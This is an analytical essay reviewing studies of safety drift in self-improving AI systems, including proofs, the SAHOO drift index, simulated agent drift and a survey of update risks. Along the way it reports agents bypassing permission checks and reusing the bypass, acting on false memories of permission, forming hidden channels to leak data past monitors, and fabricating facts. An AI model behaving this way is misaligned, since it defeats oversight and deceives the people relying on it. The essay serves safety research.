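The rest of the proof concerns rare safe behaviours, which may be missing from the N examples by chance, just as a rare word may be missing from a generated text. Wang and colleagues assume that when a behaviour and everything similar to it are missing from the examples, training lowers its expected probability by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. They conclude that the agents gradually forget rare safe behaviours, so D grows.

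### What the proof leaves open

The inequality allows the information to stay the same. If every generation passes on an exact copy of its parameters, the millionth generation has as much information about the standard as the first.

Agents that keep learning can't copy everything unchanged, but they could keep a sealed copy of the first model and change the rest. The system would still meet the definition of isolation, since no new information about the standard would enter. Wang and colleagues propose a similar remedy, in which the agents would be compared with the original model after a set number of rounds and partly reset if they had moved too far. A closed system can therefore contain the reference it uses for repair, although it also has to keep the checking procedure intact.

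A system can also have information about a standard without following it. Von Neumann's memory that always gave the wrong answer had lost no information, because its user could reverse each answer. A model could likewise encode exactly what people consider harmful and still do it.

Agents can become safer without new information. Suppose 90 per cent of their outputs are safe, and their filter accepts every safe output but only a fifth of the unsafe ones. Then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.02), or 97.8 per cent, of the accepted outputs are safe. If the next generation reproduces that share and uses the same filter, the figure rises to 99.6 per cent. The proof's model permits such a filter. A filter that accepted unsafe outputs more often than safe ones would make the agents less safe, so isolation alone doesn't determine whether safety improves or declines.

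The predicted decline therefore depends on the assumption about missing examples, which covers only the rounds in which a behaviour is missing. In other rounds, chance may produce more examples of the behaviour than expected. If training reproduces the frequencies in the sample, the behaviour's frequency drifts randomly, as in the word-counting example.

D still tends to rise under such drift, because it increases more when a behaviour loses probability than it decreases when the behaviour gains the same amount. For a given share of the standard, halving a behaviour's probability adds 0.69 units to D, while raising it by half subtracts only 0.41. This part of the argument is essentially model collapse applied to safety. The collapse starts only once some part of the safe behaviour has become as rare as about one output in N, so larger samples delay it.

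The measure also counts lost variety as lost safety, so a harmless model can score worse than one that gives harmful answers. Suppose the standard is spread evenly over 1,000 acceptable answers. A model that gives one of them 99 per cent of the time, and divides the other 1 per cent evenly among the rest, has a D of 4.6 although it never gives a harmful answer. A model that gives harmful answers 10 per cent of the time but otherwise keeps the full variety has a D of 0.11.

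An isolated system can't recover information about the standard once that information is gone from every part of the system. It also can't find out what people would want in cases that the original information doesn't settle. Isolation prevents outside repair, but it doesn't cause the errors itself.

### Twenty rounds of self-evolution

Wang and colleagues also tested two self-evolving systems built on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. In one, a questioner wrote problems for a solver, and both were trained on the results by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In the other, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries in a memory. Each system ran for 20 rounds.

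The team tested every round's agents with 50 harmful requests, using an automated attack that searches for text that will make a model comply. They recorded how often the attack succeeded and how harmful the answers were, from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). They also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

With reinforcement learning, the harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1, attacks succeeded more often, and truthfulness fell. The system with a memory lost its resistance to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster.

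A starting score of 3.6 means the attack already produced quite harmful answers before any self-evolution. The experiment therefore shows that a weak defence got weaker, but not whether a strong one would have weakened too.

The harm score rose by an average of 0.025 per round, or about 0.5 over 20 rounds. A random walk with a typical step of 0.11 would also move about 0.5 in 20 rounds, in either direction. Both systems got worse on both tests, which suggests directed drift, but the tests aren't independent if one change in the model affects both. Repeating the experiment ten times would help, because the average of ten such random walks would typically end within about 0.16 of its starting point. An average rise of 0.5 would then be hard to explain by chance.

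Even if the drift were directed, that wouldn't show that isolation caused it, because the paper describes no control run in which the same model trained for 20 rounds with outside correction. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which apparently harmless fine-tuning also weakened a model's safety behaviour, so some or all of the decline could come from further training of any kind.

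The third set of evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined it and wrote doctrine. Another agent repeated the same compliment about software architecture in reply to a call to overthrow humanity. Wang and colleagues interpret these cases as decay in a closed system, though they acknowledge that a person would see the religion as role-play or noise.

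Such cases can't show drift without earlier observations of the same agents. The agent with the stock compliment, for example, may have used it from its first day. The cases also don't include a generation count or a rate of change.

### Answers revised up to 20 times

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measured change against a fixed starting point. Qwen3-8B answered a task, received feedback and tried again, for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, the team calculated a *Goal Drift Index* by comparing the new answer with the first. It combines four kinds of change, with these weights:

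- meaning, 0.38, from the distance between numerical representations of the two answers;
- the overall distribution of recent answers, 0.29;
- structure, 0.21, such as length, lists and blocks of code;
- vocabulary, 0.12.

The team chose the weights and a threshold of 0.44 to match human judgments of which answers had drifted, using 18 tasks with three cycles each. A run stopped if the index exceeded the threshold. Comparing each answer with the first, rather than with the previous one, prevents many small changes from adding up unnoticed.

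The main experiment used 63 tasks of each kind:

| Task | Quality of first and last answers | Average drift index | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 and 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 and 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 and 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The constraints included writing valid code and not inventing facts. Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were cases of overconfidence.

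The index rose early, levelled off by the third to fifth cycle, and stayed near 0.35 for programming and mathematics and slightly higher for truthfulness, which is some evidence of stability. The curve could reflect drift with repair, or a one-off change in which the model rewrites its first answer and then makes only small edits.

However, the stopping rule makes the result look more stable, because a run stopped when it crossed 0.44 and couldn't raise the later averages. Sahoo and colleagues expect that unmonitored runs would have drifted more, but they didn't test any.

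The index also measures changes in answers that may have nothing to do with the objective. If a program grows from 10 lines to 20 because the model has fixed a bug, the line count's contribution to the index reaches its maximum. Almost any improvement to an answer registers as drift. Conversely, deleting the word "not" from a long safety instruction might barely affect the index. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the first model is already misaligned, the index measures distance from a misaligned starting point.

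The experiment also covers fewer generations than the term "recursive self-improvement" suggests. Each cycle gives the model a new prompt, and the paper does not describe any retraining of the model's weights. The 20 cycles therefore produce 20 drafts of an answer, and the next task starts with the same model.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5 and 91.5 per cent. It also reports 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, although runs were supposed to stop on convergence and typically converged after eight or nine cycles.

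The paper's reported ratios of quality gained to drift are also puzzling. They are 0.67 for programming and 0.60 for truthfulness, but dividing the average gain by the average drift gives 0.38 and 0.07. Averaging the ratio task by task could explain some of the difference. If the lower figures are closer to the truth, each unit of improvement in truthfulness came with about five times as much drift as in programming, instead of slightly more, as the reported ratios imply.

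The lack of violations in the 126 programming and mathematics tasks is encouraging but doesn't rule out a slow loss. If those tasks ran for the reported average of about eight cycles, they provide about 1,000 cycles in total. If the cycles are independent, zero violations in 1,000 is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a violation rate of up to 0.3 per cent per cycle.

### Drift in simulated agents

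*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much more dramatic figures for teams of language-model agents that write business reports, analyse investments or check compliance with regulations. Its *Agent Stability Index* combines 12 measures, including how consistently the agents answer, which tools they use and how often they agree. Drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and agents that have drifted succeed at 50.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 87.3 per cent for stable ones.

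All these results come from 847 simulated workflows, not measurements of running agents, although the discussion of limitations mentions observation windows of 18 months and systems built on GPT-4 and Claude. The paper also reports that the differences are statistically significant, but this shows only that two groups of simulated runs differ. Running more simulations would make the result more significant without making the model more realistic.

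In the simulation, the stability index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 after 300 interactions. This acceleration depends on the rules and settings that the researcher chose. The same acceleration in real agents would be good evidence of directed drift that reinforces itself.

Rath suggests a plausible mechanism for drift, in which an agent's past answers become part of its later input, so one needlessly long answer may encourage another. Giving the simulated agents examples from their first interactions reduced drift by 70.4 per cent, while periodically summarising their history reduced it by 51.9 per cent. The examples stay fixed, whereas a summary can repeat mistakes from the history it condenses. The comparison is worth repeating with real agents, though it would measure drift within one long period of use, since these agents neither change their weights nor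 train successors.

### What studies have observed across updates

Gong and colleagues distinguish six kinds of change that can make self-improving systems less safe. They also separate evidence that an update did harm from evidence that the harm lasts or grows over later updates. For most of the six, the evidence covers less than the full process:

| Kind of change | What studies have observed | What remains uncertain |
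|---|---|---|
| Shifting priorities | Training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour more broadly | Whether priorities keep shifting over successive updates |
| Accumulating errors | Models trained repeatedly on generated data can become less accurate and varied | How much this reduces safety |
| Contaminated experience | Agents with false memories of permission take unauthorised actions | How far such errors spread into later skills and versions |
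| Weakened safeguards | Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals | Whether safeguards survive long series of different updates |
| Changing evaluators | AI judges favour certain positions and styles | Whether training on outputs they selected makes these biases worse |
| Inherited risks | Students can acquire hidden traits from teachers, and planted behaviours can survive safety training | How far such traits travel down a lineage |

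The effects of repeated model training are best documented for accuracy and variety of output, as in model collapse. Much of the evidence on safeguards and inherited traits comes from a single round of training or a single transfer from teacher to student. Such a result may be one-off damage, and it counts as drift only if later updates add to the harm.

The survey gives a hypothetical example of how one mistake could spread. A coding agent finds a way round a permission check and saves it as a reusable skill. The skill earns high scores because it completes tasks, so the agent keeps using it, and developers train a new model on the resulting work. Deleting the original skill then no longer removes the behaviour.

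Selection can also give the changes a direction. In an example from Gong and colleagues, one proposed update leads to harmful actions 10 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would give an average of 20 per cent. An evaluator that always chooses the second, perhaps because that update helps the system complete more tasks, adds ten percentage points to this average. If the same preference operates in every round, the lineage drifts towards harm even when the proposed updates have no overall tendency towards it. To measure this effect, developers have to keep and test the updates they rejected.

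Behaviour can also change through repeated feedback while the weights stay fixed. The survey cites an experiment by Dineen and colleagues in which agents developed hidden ways to communicate, which let them leak confidential information despite explicit restrictions and monitoring of their messages. The feedback rewarded success at the task, so this looks more like directed change than random drift.

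Trends are harder to interpret when the evaluator changes. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the results. If a developer replaces the judge and the model together, the score can rise because the model has improved or because the new judge is more lenient.

Gong and colleagues recommend keeping old versions and scoring them again. Suppose an old judge gives version 1 a score of 60, and a new judge gives version 2 a score of 75. If the new judge gives version 1 a score of 70, only five points of the 15-point increase come from a difference between the versions, and the other ten come from the change of judge.

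### How to tell the kinds of drift apart

Gong and colleagues propose estimating the effect of updates from the difference in scores between two systems that start from the same state, one allowed to update and the other frozen. Both get the same tasks, and a fixed outside evaluator scores them. If both get worse, the cause may be harder tasks or a longer history of interactions.

Researchers can't tell directed drift from bad luck using one such pair, but they can using several copies. Random drift spreads the copies apart but leaves their average about the same, while directed drift moves the average further in each round. One-off damage shows up as a sudden change followed by a level stretch.

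Suppose each update adds a random error of typical size 1 and a bias of 0.1 towards harm. In one lineage, the accumulated bias takes 100 rounds to equal the accumulated noise. With 25 lineages, the noise in their average is a fifth as large, so the bias equals it after four rounds and is more than twice as large after 20. Researchers who can run only 20 rounds can still look for directed drift by running more lineages.

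Researchers can test whether damage has spread beyond its source by removing the source, such as a false memory, and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. If the harmful behaviour continues, another part of the system is now causing it. They can then repair the system and let it keep updating to see whether the fault returns, as it may if the repair missed an affected skill or summary.

When the error rate changes between generations, testing more copies can't replace following a lineage for many generations. In the example of compounding misalignment, one response in 10,000 is misaligned at first, and the rate grows by half each generation. After five generations, it is still only about one in 1,300, so testing 1,000 responses from each copy would turn up fewer than one misaligned response per copy on average. After 20 generations, about a third of all responses would be misaligned.
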